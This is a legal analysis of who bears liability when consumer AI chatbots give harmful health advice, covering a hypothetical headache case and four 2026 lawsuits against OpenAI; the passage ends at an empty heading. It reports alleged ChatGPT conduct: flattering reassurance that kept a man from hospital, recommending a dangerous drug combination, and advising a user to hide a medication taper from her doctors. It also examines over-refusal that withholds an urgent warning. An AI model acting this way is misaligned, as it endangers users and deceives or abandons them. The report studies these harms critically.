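# Who is liable when a consumer AI system gives harmful health advice

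## Health advice from chatbots, and how injury law assigns losses

A consumer health chatbot is an AI system that answers health questions from members of the public, whether or not its maker built it for health. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, the best known, are general-purpose chatbots. No clinician reads the question or checks the answer. When a wrong answer harms a user, tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, determines who pays. American courts have only begun to apply it to these systems. One early suit to block an OpenAI health product was filed a day before the product's release (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit*, 2026).

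In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI offered help with test results and appointments but said the service was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Within days Anthropic let paying American subscribers share their records with Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pushes into healthcare to help patients understand their medical records* (2026). In July OpenAI moved its health feature into ordinary ChatGPT conversations and began offering it to American adults, including those on the free plan. People with early access had held more than 70 per cent of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The July change makes it harder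 for lawyers to distinguish chatbots built for health from chatbots that people happen to ask about health.

In a poll of 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a non-profit health policy research organisation, found that 32 per cent had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. The most common purpose was looking up symptoms and conditions. But 16 per cent of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor, the use in which a wrong answer can most directly delay treatment. Of those who asked about physical health, 58 per cent said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Nearly one user in five gave the cost of care as a major reason for asking AI, and about as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. When KFF (2026) polled another 2,480 adults in May, 29 per cent said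 they used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in June 2024. Estimates vary with the wording of the question. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey cited by PBS, only about two in ten adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

The developers' figures are much larger because they cover the whole world. OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking health and wellness questions in January 2026, and more than 300 million in July. Those totals include questions about exercise routines and doctors' appointments as well as symptoms, so they overstate the number of people who ask for anything like a diagnosis. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic studied about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest category, at 27 per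 cent, and some users told Claude they were asking because they could not reach or afford a professional.

### How a chatbot comes to answer, hedge or refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. The model writes its answer one word or word-fragment at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure does not guarantee that a sentence is true, though many products add a web search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, define a hallucination as fluent, confident output that is incorrect or fabricated, and they point out that the fluency gives the user no sign of the error.

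Developers then train the model further, first on examples of good answers and afterwards by reward: the model produces sample answers, a grader scores them, and the training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The examples teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reward stage each sample answer receives two scores between 0 and 1, *h* for helpfulness and *s* for compliance with the safety policy, and the reward is their product:

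*r* = *h* × *s*

As an illustration with invented numbers, a detailed but forbidden answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.1. A refusal that also points the user to proper help might get 0.5, so training pushes the model toward that kind of response. Under OpenAI's earlier method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

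Yuan and colleagues focused on dangerous requests, and their listed test topics include wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. Someone who describes a headache isn't asking for anything forbidden, so other guidance shapes the reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wanted the assistant to inform users on medical matters, leave "definitive advice" to licensed professionals, and add a short disclaimer or a suggestion to seek help. In one example, a user got dizzy on standing up. The approved reply explained the typical cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, mentioned what can bring it on and described when to see a doctor. The disapproved reply gave only the diagnosis. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five core values, as it announced in October 2026 in *An updated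 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, and the company grades its models against criteria based on the physicians' views on urgency, caution and referral. Developers can also make a model hedge less. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 change to one model that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Whether a chatbot diagnoses, hedges, refers or refuses therefore depends largely on choices its developer made beforehand, and a claimant's lawyer will look for evidence of those choices.

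### Negligence and strict liability

The usual legal claim for an accidental injury is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, negligence is mostly state law developed by judges case by case, so the details vary by state. To win, the claimant must prove that each of four elements is more likely than not: duty, breach, causation and damage.

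A duty is a legal obligation to take care towards the person who got hurt. Drivers owe one to other road users and doctors to their patients, but American law generally does not require a bystander to rescue a stranger. It is unsettled whether a company owes a duty to everyone who types a symptom into its chatbot.

Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. For a professional the yardstick is the standard of the profession, and lawyers call the claim malpractice. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known general formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless, on his account, if

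*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Juries rarely do the sum, but it helps to show what scale does to the argument. If one in a million of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week received a dangerous answer, that would make 300 people a week, while the developer would pay for much of the repair only once.

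To establish causation, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that it was closely enough connected to the breach, usually by being foreseeable, for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Proof can fail simply because the conversation with the chatbot is unavailable. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with a bromide compound after consulting ChatGPT and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned for certain what ChatGPT had told him.

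Finally, damage means an actual injury or loss. The court awards money for the resulting treatment costs, lost earnings and pain. A user who ignores a dangerous answer has no claim in negligence.

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes, however careful the company was. Suppose a kettle maker inspects every unit with the best equipment available, but one still leaves the factory with a cracked handle and scalds its buyer. The buyer would probably lose a negligence claim, because the maker took reasonable care. Under strict liability, she can win by proving that the handle was cracked and that the crack caused the burn.

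Strict liability differs less from negligence when the complaint is about a design or a missing warning. Many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, given the alternatives, which is close to asking whether a reasonable company would have chosen it. This kind of strict liability also applies only to products, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is a product.

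### Who could bear the loss

Unless a claim succeeds, the user bears the loss. Meghan O'Connor, a health lawyer at Quarles & Brady, says the AI developer, the patient and the provider could share responsibility. She told MedCity News (2026) that the allocation would be "highly fact-dependent" and would probably take years of litigation to clarify.

The obvious defendant is the developer, the company that builds the AI system. Sometimes a separate deployer, such as another company or a hospital, offers the system to users, but OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. Developers describe their systems in conflicting ways. A claimant would quote Anthropic's summary of its principles for Claude, where it compares the chatbot to "a brilliant friend" with a doctor's knowledge. In its defense, the company would quote its study of personal guidance, where it states that Claude is "not designed to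 provide medical guidance or professional care".

Jackman observes in *ChatGPT vs. MD* that in conventional medicine the clinician is responsible for a mistake even when a machine contributed to it. Someone harmed by a consumer chatbot's advice has no clinician to sue, unless they also saw one who made a separate error. DeVerna and colleagues write that AI in clinics is subject to safeguards, which they list as licensing, malpractice liability, device regulation and institutional review, and that consumer chatbots are entirely outside that system.

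The user's health insurer pays for her treatment and may then try to recover the money from whoever is liable. A liability insurer pays on behalf of a developer, hospital or doctor, within the limits of the policy. Even if the user wins, she may recover less than her full loss, because under comparative fault a court reduces her damages by her share of the blame.

Decided cases offer little direct guidance so far. Stanford FSI's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and a co-author looked for patterns in more than 800 tort cases, but those cases involved conventional software as well as AI and extended well beyond health care. Matthew Chun, a 2022–2023 student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, thought that a patient harmed by ChatGPT's misinformation might have an untested claim under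 consumer protection law, but he saw few other ways to hold AI providers accountable. He wrote before the current lawsuits, whose legal arguments are easier to compare on a single set of facts.

### The headache case

A woman of 48 gets a sudden, severe headache, the worst of her life, that peaks within a minute. She describes it to a chatbot and asks what it could be. The chatbot replies that it is probably a migraine and suggests resting in a dark room and seeing a doctor if the pain persists. The screen displays a reminder to check important facts. She lies down and waits a day. The cause is a burst artery bleeding over the surface of her brain. By the time she reaches hospital, she has bled a second time, and she survives with a weak arm and lasting trouble finding words.

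Emergency doctors treat a headache that strikes this fast as a warning sign. Most people who have one turn out not to have a bleed, so "probably a migraine" may be tolerable as a statement of odds, but it is bad advice because the small chance of a bleed is reason enough to go to hospital at once. Advising less urgent care than a condition requires is called under-triage. Causation is also hard to establish in this case. The first bleed did some of the damage before she consulted the chatbot, and experts could disagree about how much of the rest prompt treatment would have prevented. She might also have waited a day without any chatbot.

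The facts above describe the *free chatbot* case. She uses a general-purpose system on a free plan, and her own description is the only information it has. One company is both developer and deployer.

With the *linked product*, she has connected her medical records and allowed the chatbot to use them. The records show that she has high blood pressure and that her mother died of a burst artery in the brain. Both raise her risk, but the chatbot still answers that she probably has a migraine. This makes it harder for the developer to argue that she left out something important. The developer must also contend with its own publicity. OpenAI, for example, promotes answers that draw on a user's records and models that have become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

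The *hospital chatbot* is on the website of the hospital where she is a registered patient. The hospital licensed the underlying model from a developer, wrote its instructions and put its own name on it, but no nurse or doctor sees the exchange. Here the developer and deployer are separate organisations, so each can blame the other. The hospital already owes its patients a duty of care in the rest of its work, so her lawyer can begin with a familiar legal argument.

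The *refusing chatbot* tells her that it cannot answer medical questions and that she should consult a professional. It gives no hint of urgency, so she takes a painkiller and waits, with the same result. Nobody has given her false information. This is over-refusal, which means that a system declines to answer when a careful answer would have helped. The chatbot could have declined to name a cause and still given her all she needed by urging her to call an ambulance. A company that fears being sued over bad answers may prefer blanket refusals, but Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that this sort of caution can itself create liability. He reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms but give the full clinical picture when a physician describes the same ones, which suggests that the models could often have given the missing warning. The developer's best reply is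 that nobody has to rescue a stranger, but that reply is weaker if the company invited her to ask.

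## The lawsuits over chatbot health advice

Between May and October 2026, users or their families brought four suits against OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told the users about illness, drugs or medication. Two of the users died, a third nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, and the fourth went into hospital with mental health problems. Most of the public evidence comes from complaints, which open a case by setting out the claimants' version of events. The claimants' lawyers choose which chat messages to quote, and OpenAI has so far responded publicly mainly in short press statements.

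### Winters: reassurance before a pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters's suit is the closest of the four to the headache case, because he alleges that a chatbot's reassurance kept him out of hospital. Winters, 55, was a pastor with bowel and prostate problems that doctors had taken about two years to diagnose. According to his complaint, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, he began using ChatGPT in June 2024, mostly for everyday questions. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and recommended consulting a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test, and ChatGPT interpreted the result without sending him to a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan. His lawyers, who include Tech Justice Law, present a graph of his messages over time and allege that the disclaimers became rarer as he used ChatGPT more.

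By then Winters had uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had switched on by default, had retained details about his health and his faith. His use of ChatGPT was therefore closer to using the linked product in the headache case than to using the free chatbot.

On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. Four days later a worse spell forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency medical staff examined him at the church and said he appeared stable. He alleges that ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It approved of him resting in a recliner and told him he was doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On 10 June he was too dizzy to stand and had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph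 of the floor between him and the recliner, and it explained how to get back. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

In the hours before he collapsed, he asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to hospital. It described the tenderness as "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing complaints. On the morning of 13 July he called an ambulance. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived, but he says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

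Winters's lawyers rely on two medical explanations that partly conflict. His doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner a cause of the clots. But they also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, the clots may have formed before he began staying in the recliner, and the better allegation is that ChatGPT mistook them for a nerve disorder and talked him out of the tests that would have found them. OpenAI can also point to the emergency staff, who saw him in person on 8 June and were not alarmed.

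Winters has unusually good evidence of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including hundreds of messages and hospital notes that mention the chatbot. The doctors of the man who poisoned himself with bromide never recovered his conversation with ChatGPT. One of Winters's doctors wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)". This note helps Winters show that the diagnosis was wrong, but OpenAI can also quote it, because a doctor who saw him attributed the diagnosis to him rather than to a company.

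### Turner-Scott: a fatal overdose

On 12 May 2026, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of Turner-Scott's son, Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes the 57-page complaint. Nelson had used ChatGPT since 2023 for homework and general questions, and he once told his mother that it "had to be right" because it had access to "everything on the internet".

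In January 2024 Nelson began asking ChatGPT whether he could safely combine various drugs. It refused at first, and a screenshot from April 2024 shows one refusal. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, in May. His parents allege that ChatGPT then answered his drug questions in growing detail. They blame OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which they say directed the model at the time to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use. ChatGPT's memory recorded that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder. His parents argue that this record made the drug advice more personal when it should have led to a referral for treatment.

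Nelson died on 31 May 2025. That morning, according to PPC Land, he was talking to ChatGPT about the plant-based drug kratom and a prescription sedative. Earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT had warned that a mixture of this sort was "how people stop breathing". His parents allege that it still recommended the sedative for his nausea from kratom and did not suggest medical attention when his symptoms worsened. He died from a combination of kratom, the sedative and alcohol. The mixture that ChatGPT "actively recommended", as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), did not include alcohol, so experts will probably argue about alcohol's role in his death.

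OpenAI's spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company told Scripps News that ChatGPT had initially refused to give information on substance abuse and had provided it only after further prompts. Nelson's lawyers call the dosage recommendation on the last day "unprompted" in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. Both descriptions could be accurate, since they may refer to different exchanges. OpenAI can use the early refusals to argue that Nelson pushed past a safeguard, a defence based on the user's own conduct, while his parents can use them as proof that the company knew how to make ChatGPT refuse. Turner-Scott told CBS News that "they took away the programming that did that".

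### Rosenthal and Wan: changes to prescribed medicine

Nelson was asking about recreational drugs, but the two suits from October 2026 concern treatment, for which a patient normally has a doctor to consult.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he says the chatbot helped him select medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He argues that OpenAI broke California law by advising him on treatment. His case may be difficult to prove because he was already struggling with his mental health when he asked for help, so he would need to separate the effect of the advice from the course the illness would have taken anyway.

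Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that they also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) lists OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, as a defendant too.

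The alleged advice to hide the changes could matter more than the tapering schedule. Doctors do sometimes taper anti-seizure drugs, under supervision, because stopping them can bring seizures back. A chatbot that explained this and sent the user to her neurologist would have done little harm, even if it had also described how tapering works. Advice to conceal the taper would have kept the person best placed to stop it from knowing about it. Her parents must still prove that the taper contributed to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had tested that allegation.

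### What the claimants plead and what they want

Turner-Scott and Scott plead nine claims and Winters pleads eight, and seven of the claims are essentially the same in both suits. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent the claimants in both cases. Both suits allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If a court decides that strict liability does not apply to a chatbot, the negligence claims can survive.

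Besides wrong answers, the lawyers object to several features of GPT-4o's design: its memory, its human-like expressions of sympathy, its readiness to agree with the user and its habit of ending replies with an offer to continue. They allege that these features made users trust bad advice and keep returning for more. Winters's lawyers base the failure-to-warn claim on the only label they say OpenAI attached, a line telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The woman in the headache case saw a similar reminder.

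A fifth claim is that ChatGPT's medical advice amounts to the unlicensed practice of medicine, and Winters's lawyers argue that a breach of the licensing statutes should count as negligence per se. One of those statutes, on AI systems that imply they hold a health care licence, took effect on 1 January 2026. Nelson died and Winters collapsed in 2025, so their lawyers will have to explain why the statute applies to earlier conduct. Wan's parents may have less trouble because she died after that date, although the dates of her conversations would matter.

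The claimants use the sixth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, to seek court orders against the company. The seventh is against Altman personally. They allege that he took over the safety work before GPT-4o's release and allowed about a week for testing that should have taken months, because he wanted to launch a day before an announcement by Google. They argue that he became liable himself by taking on a duty the company owed its users and carrying it out carelessly. Nelson's parents also bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival action, which continues the claim their son would have had. Winters also claims invasion of privacy under the California constitution, arguing that ChatGPT interfered with his freedom of thought.

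Parts of Winters's complaint read as though his lawyers had adapted them from another case. They cite statutes that govern claims on behalf of the dead, though he is alive. They also write that an ordinary consumer would expect ChatGPT not to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", though his main injury was a blood clot. Courts usually let claimants correct such errors. The second is more serious because the consumer-expectations test is one of the two ways to prove a design defect in California, and the sentence does not describe what went wrong for him.

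All of these claimants want money, but Nelson's parents and Winters also want court orders that would affect many more people. They ask a judge to make OpenAI suspend its consumer health product until independent auditors find it safe. Winters, who filed on 22 July 2026, also wants ChatGPT to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to end a conversation automatically when the user needs immediate medical help. The last request could backfire, because if ChatGPT simply ended the conversation with the woman in the headache case, she would be no better off than with the refusing chatbot.

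### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's main response has been the same in both cases. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News, in response to Winters, that the company does not design ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* also reports Winters's argument that ChatGPT had moved from giving information to practising medicine. OpenAI's statement about the product's purpose does not settle the claim, because product law also covers uses that the maker could reasonably foresee. According to Winters's complaint, OpenAI promoted models like GPT-4o as able to "widen access to health-related information", so it almost certainly foresaw that users would ask health questions.

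GPT-4o is no longer available. This cannot undo a past injury, but it may persuade a judge that an order to destroy the model is unnecessary. To avoid discouraging companies from fixing their products, California generally does not let claimants use later improvements to prove negligence, but its supreme court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. Both complaints cite a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched months after Nelson's death and Winters's collapse, so the results are only indirect evidence of how GPT-4o behaved in 2025.

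### The coordinated proceeding in California

California allows a judge to gather similar cases from different counties into one proceeding so that a single court can manage the shared evidence and legal arguments, though each claimant still has to prove their own injury. Seven claimants asked for this in November 2025 and proposed the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The cases are now coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431, under the broader title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

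The order covers twelve suits, eight from the petition and four that followed. OpenAI supported coordination, but two claimants opposed it, including Matthew Raine, whose family is suing over the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, OpenAI could not pursue motions arguing that the complaints fail in law even if every allegation is true. Courts often first rule on whether a chatbot counts as a product when they decide such motions, so the pause also delayed any such ruling.

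Most of these cases concern suicide or delusion. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven of them on 6 November 2025 for families of people who had died by suicide and for survivors of delusional disorders. One survivor, Jacob Irwin, spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. Tech Justice Law says he had come to treat ChatGPT as an "AI brother" and to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light.

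Irwin alleges that months of conversation harmed his mind, and that harm may not have depended on any single answer. A health-advice case usually involves a specific statement that a doctor can check. For example, an expert can tell a jury whether groin tenderness in a man who has barely moved for weeks calls for urgent tests. The user's aim also differed, because Winters wanted to get well and the harm came from advice he believed would help him. His case therefore avoids the arguments over whether a suicide breaks the causal link between a company's conduct and a death.

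The two kinds of case overlap, and the lawyers have reasons to blur the distinction. Winters and Nelson's parents plead emotional dependence along with medical error, which makes their cases more like the coordinated ones and makes the same internal OpenAI documents relevant. The woman in the headache case could not plead dependence, because she asked one question and got one bad answer. She would have to win on the quality of that answer.

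The February order does not list the four health suits because they were all filed after it. Later cases can join the coordinated cases, as four did before the January hearing. Turner-Scott and Winters share a defendant, a model and a legal team with the coordinated cases, which are practical reasons to combine them. But a judge might find that evidence about lung clots or sedatives has little in common with evidence about delusions.

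### State attorneys general and other developers

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without waiting for an injured user. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and the common law, alleging that Altman showed "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Winters lives in Florida, but he is unlikely to recover his hospital bills under that statute because it excludes claims for personal injury or death. The statute matters for health advice because it lets a state challenge how a company describes its product without proving that a particular answer harmed a particular patient.

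Other state actions are less directly about health. Texas opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Meta and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, mainly over harm to children. PPC Land reports that attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to twelve AI companies in August 2025, also about child safety.

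Character.AI was also sued over a teenager's suicide in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which lawyers now cite when arguing about whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2026, Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, including rules on accuracy. Those rules concern personal information, so the finding does not establish that OpenAI must compensate someone for bad medical advice.

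### What no court has decided

No jury has yet weighed the evidence in any of the four health suits. No court has decided whether ChatGPT's answers caused the two deaths, Winters's embolism or Rosenthal's time in hospital, or whether OpenAI must pay for them. An early ruling that a case may proceed would mean only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Trial judges also had little appellate guidance when the coordination petition was filed, and the claimants' lawyers wrote of "a paucity of appellate authority".

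| Case | Alleged error | Claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner-Scott v. OpenAI | Recommended a dangerous drug combination and did not advise medical help | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence based on unlicensed practice, unfair competition, negligent undertaking (Altman), wrongful death, survival action | Complaint filed 12 May 2026, San Francisco |
| Winters v. OpenAI | Misdiagnosed symptoms, encouraged immobility and discouraged hospital care before a pulmonary embolism | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence per se, unfair competition, negligent undertaking (Altman), invasion of privacy | Complaint filed 22 July 2026, San Francisco |
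| Rosenthal's suit | Helped choose medicines and doses, and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor | Breach of California law through unlicensed medical advice | Suit reported 16 October 2026 |
| Suit by Bowen Wan's parents | Designed a taper of anti-seizure medicine and advised hiding it from doctors | Product liability, with an allegation of unlicensed practice | Complaint filed 27 October 2026, California state court |

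## Malpractice and the unlicensed practice of medicine

In Scott Winters's complaint, his lawyers accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and treat the missing licence as proof of carelessness. None of the complaint's eight claims is for malpractice, although one of the lawyers, Matthew Bergman, says that if ChatGPT were a physician it "would be guilty of medical malpractice", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*. Courts developed malpractice law for doctors and their patients, so a claimant has to show that it also applies to a software company.

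A malpractice claimant must show that a treatment relationship existed, that the care fell below the applicable professional standard, and, as in any negligence case, that this caused damage. The medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out the rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarises American common law and sometimes influences its development. Its restatements do not bind courts, though judges often follow them.

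### Whether the user is a patient

A doctor takes on professional duties by undertaking to care for a particular person. No signed agreement is needed, and courts have sometimes found a treatment relationship after a brief conversation or a booked appointment. The Restatement would give doctors more freedom to hear about a problem before accepting the patient, but only outside emergencies. The woman in the headache case was in an emergency, even if she did not know it.

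The user described her own symptoms, and the chatbot replied with a likely cause and a plan. A doctor who had said the same by telephone would have trouble denying that he had formed a doctor-patient relationship with her. Some courts do not require such a relationship. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a hospital doctor in Minnesota spoke by telephone to a nurse practitioner and advised against admitting a patient he had never met. The patient died of an infection three days later. The state's supreme court held that the doctor could owe her a duty of care because he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his advice. A developer can also foresee that users will rely on its chatbot's advice, but the case concerned a doctor's medical decision, and another court could easily limit the ruling to doctors.

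The developer of the free chatbot would answer that she had consulted a reference tool, and would point to its terms. OpenAI's usage policies do not allow people to use ChatGPT for medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. That term is hard to reconcile with inviting users to connect their medical records, so the defence is weaker for the product that does so. It is weaker still for the hospital chatbot, because she is already the hospital's patient. She would struggle to show a treatment relationship with the chatbot that refuses, since a doctor who turns a stranger away has generally not formed one.

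### Which professional standard

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon write that malpractice standards do not apply to algorithms, because algorithms have no professional licence. They add that no court has yet defined a standard for a reasonable AI system. DeVerna and colleagues want legislators to close this gap by extending physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance.

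A developer's lack of a medical licence does not by itself rule out holding it to a doctor's standard of care. Courts have long required unlicensed people who offer treatment to show the skill of those who offer it lawfully, because otherwise an unlicensed practitioner would face a lower standard than a doctor. The question is then whether the company offered treatment, and its advertising is relevant to the answer. The Restatement lists a provider's own representations among the circumstances that can shape the standard. A developer that compares its chatbot to a friend with a doctor's knowledge has made it easier for a claimant to argue for a doctor's standard.

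A harder obstacle is that the defendant is a company. Hospitals are companies too, and they regularly pay for malpractice, usually through vicarious liability, an employer's responsibility for wrongs that its staff commit at work. But vicarious liability requires an employee who treated the patient badly, and no person wrote the chatbot's answer. An engineer may have trained the model carelessly, but that is not treating a patient. Hospitals also have duties of their own, such as choosing competent staff, but the Restatement imposes these on bodies that provide or arrange care through medical professionals. OpenAI pays physicians to review sample answers, not to care for users. Malpractice law fits the hospital chatbot better, because a hospital that lets software decide how urgently its patients need care has made a decision about their treatment.

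The Restatement's malpractice standard can be applied where no professional custom exists, which addresses another objection from critics, that a standard built on custom is useless in such cases. For much of the twentieth century, American courts asked what doctors ordinarily do. Under the Restatement's change, which Nikolic (2026) traces in *Regarded as Competent*, a doctor must instead show the level of skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Customary practice is now evidence of competence. The commentary expressly covers situations that lack an established approach, where the jury asks what similar professionals across the country believe would be competent. The abstract of *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), published in *JAMA*, describes the change as a move towards a more patient-centred idea of reasonable care. Not every court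 has adopted the new standard. New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis.

A claimant therefore does not need to show an established custom among chatbots, but she still has to say who the "similar medical providers" are. If they are emergency doctors or the nurses who staff telephone advice lines, the standard for a sudden severe headache is well known. If they are other chatbots, the developer can defend a poor answer by showing that its rivals' products give the same one. Nikolic identifies a related weakness in the Restatement, which protects an approach that a respectable minority of professionals accepts. In one of its examples, a surgeon who uses an older tourniquet technique is not in breach, even though the patient's expert says it damages nerves, because a respectable minority still uses it. Nikolic argues that a practice should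 lose this protection once the evidence shows that it exposes patients to avoidable harm. This condition would matter a great deal if courts ever let AI developers define competence for themselves, because a young industry can adopt a practice before anyone has measured its effects.

### Engineers as the professionals

Some scholars would apply a professional standard of care to the people who build AI systems, which avoids treating the software as a doctor. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) asks when the law should let an occupation set its own standard of care. According to Rebecca Crootof's Jotwell review, Choi considers whether the work requires judgement under substantial uncertainty, whether some serious harm is statistically unavoidable even when people do the work well, and whether they perform an essential service. He thinks AI development meets the first two conditions but not yet the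 third, so he favours strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he expects courts to move to a professional standard where experts disagree and to ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on a baseline.

Crootof uses OpenAI to show how a professional standard of care could help an AI company more than ordinary negligence would. In March 2023 the company published a list of foreseeable harms and its attempts to reduce them. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that those attempts were inadequate or that the company should not have released the technology so widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it was doing more than most of its competitors. Sharma (2025) doubts that a new standard of care would reform AI development by itself. She wants AI engineering to become a true profession, with governing institutions and a professional culture.

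People now ask ChatGPT health questions so often that Choi's condition about ordinary life may already be close to satisfied. But his argument doesn't obviously help the developer in the headache case. Emergency doctors agree that someone with this headache should go to hospital at once, even though engineers may disagree about how to train a model. Under Choi's reasoning, the doctors' agreement favors a standard of ordinary reasonable care.

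Etkin and Joralemon suggest borrowing the standard from medicine for questions about illegal drugs. American doctors may not prescribe certain illegal drugs, but they may counsel patients on the risks of taking them, and professional bodies encourage this. Under this standard, a reasonable chatbot would answer accurately about dangerous interactions, refuse to help with manufacture and refer the user to a specialist. A court would then have definite criteria for judging the chatbot's conduct. Nelson's parents could argue that ChatGPT fell short of the standard by warning of a dangerous mixture and then, as they allege, recommending part of it.

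### Whether the answer was bad enough

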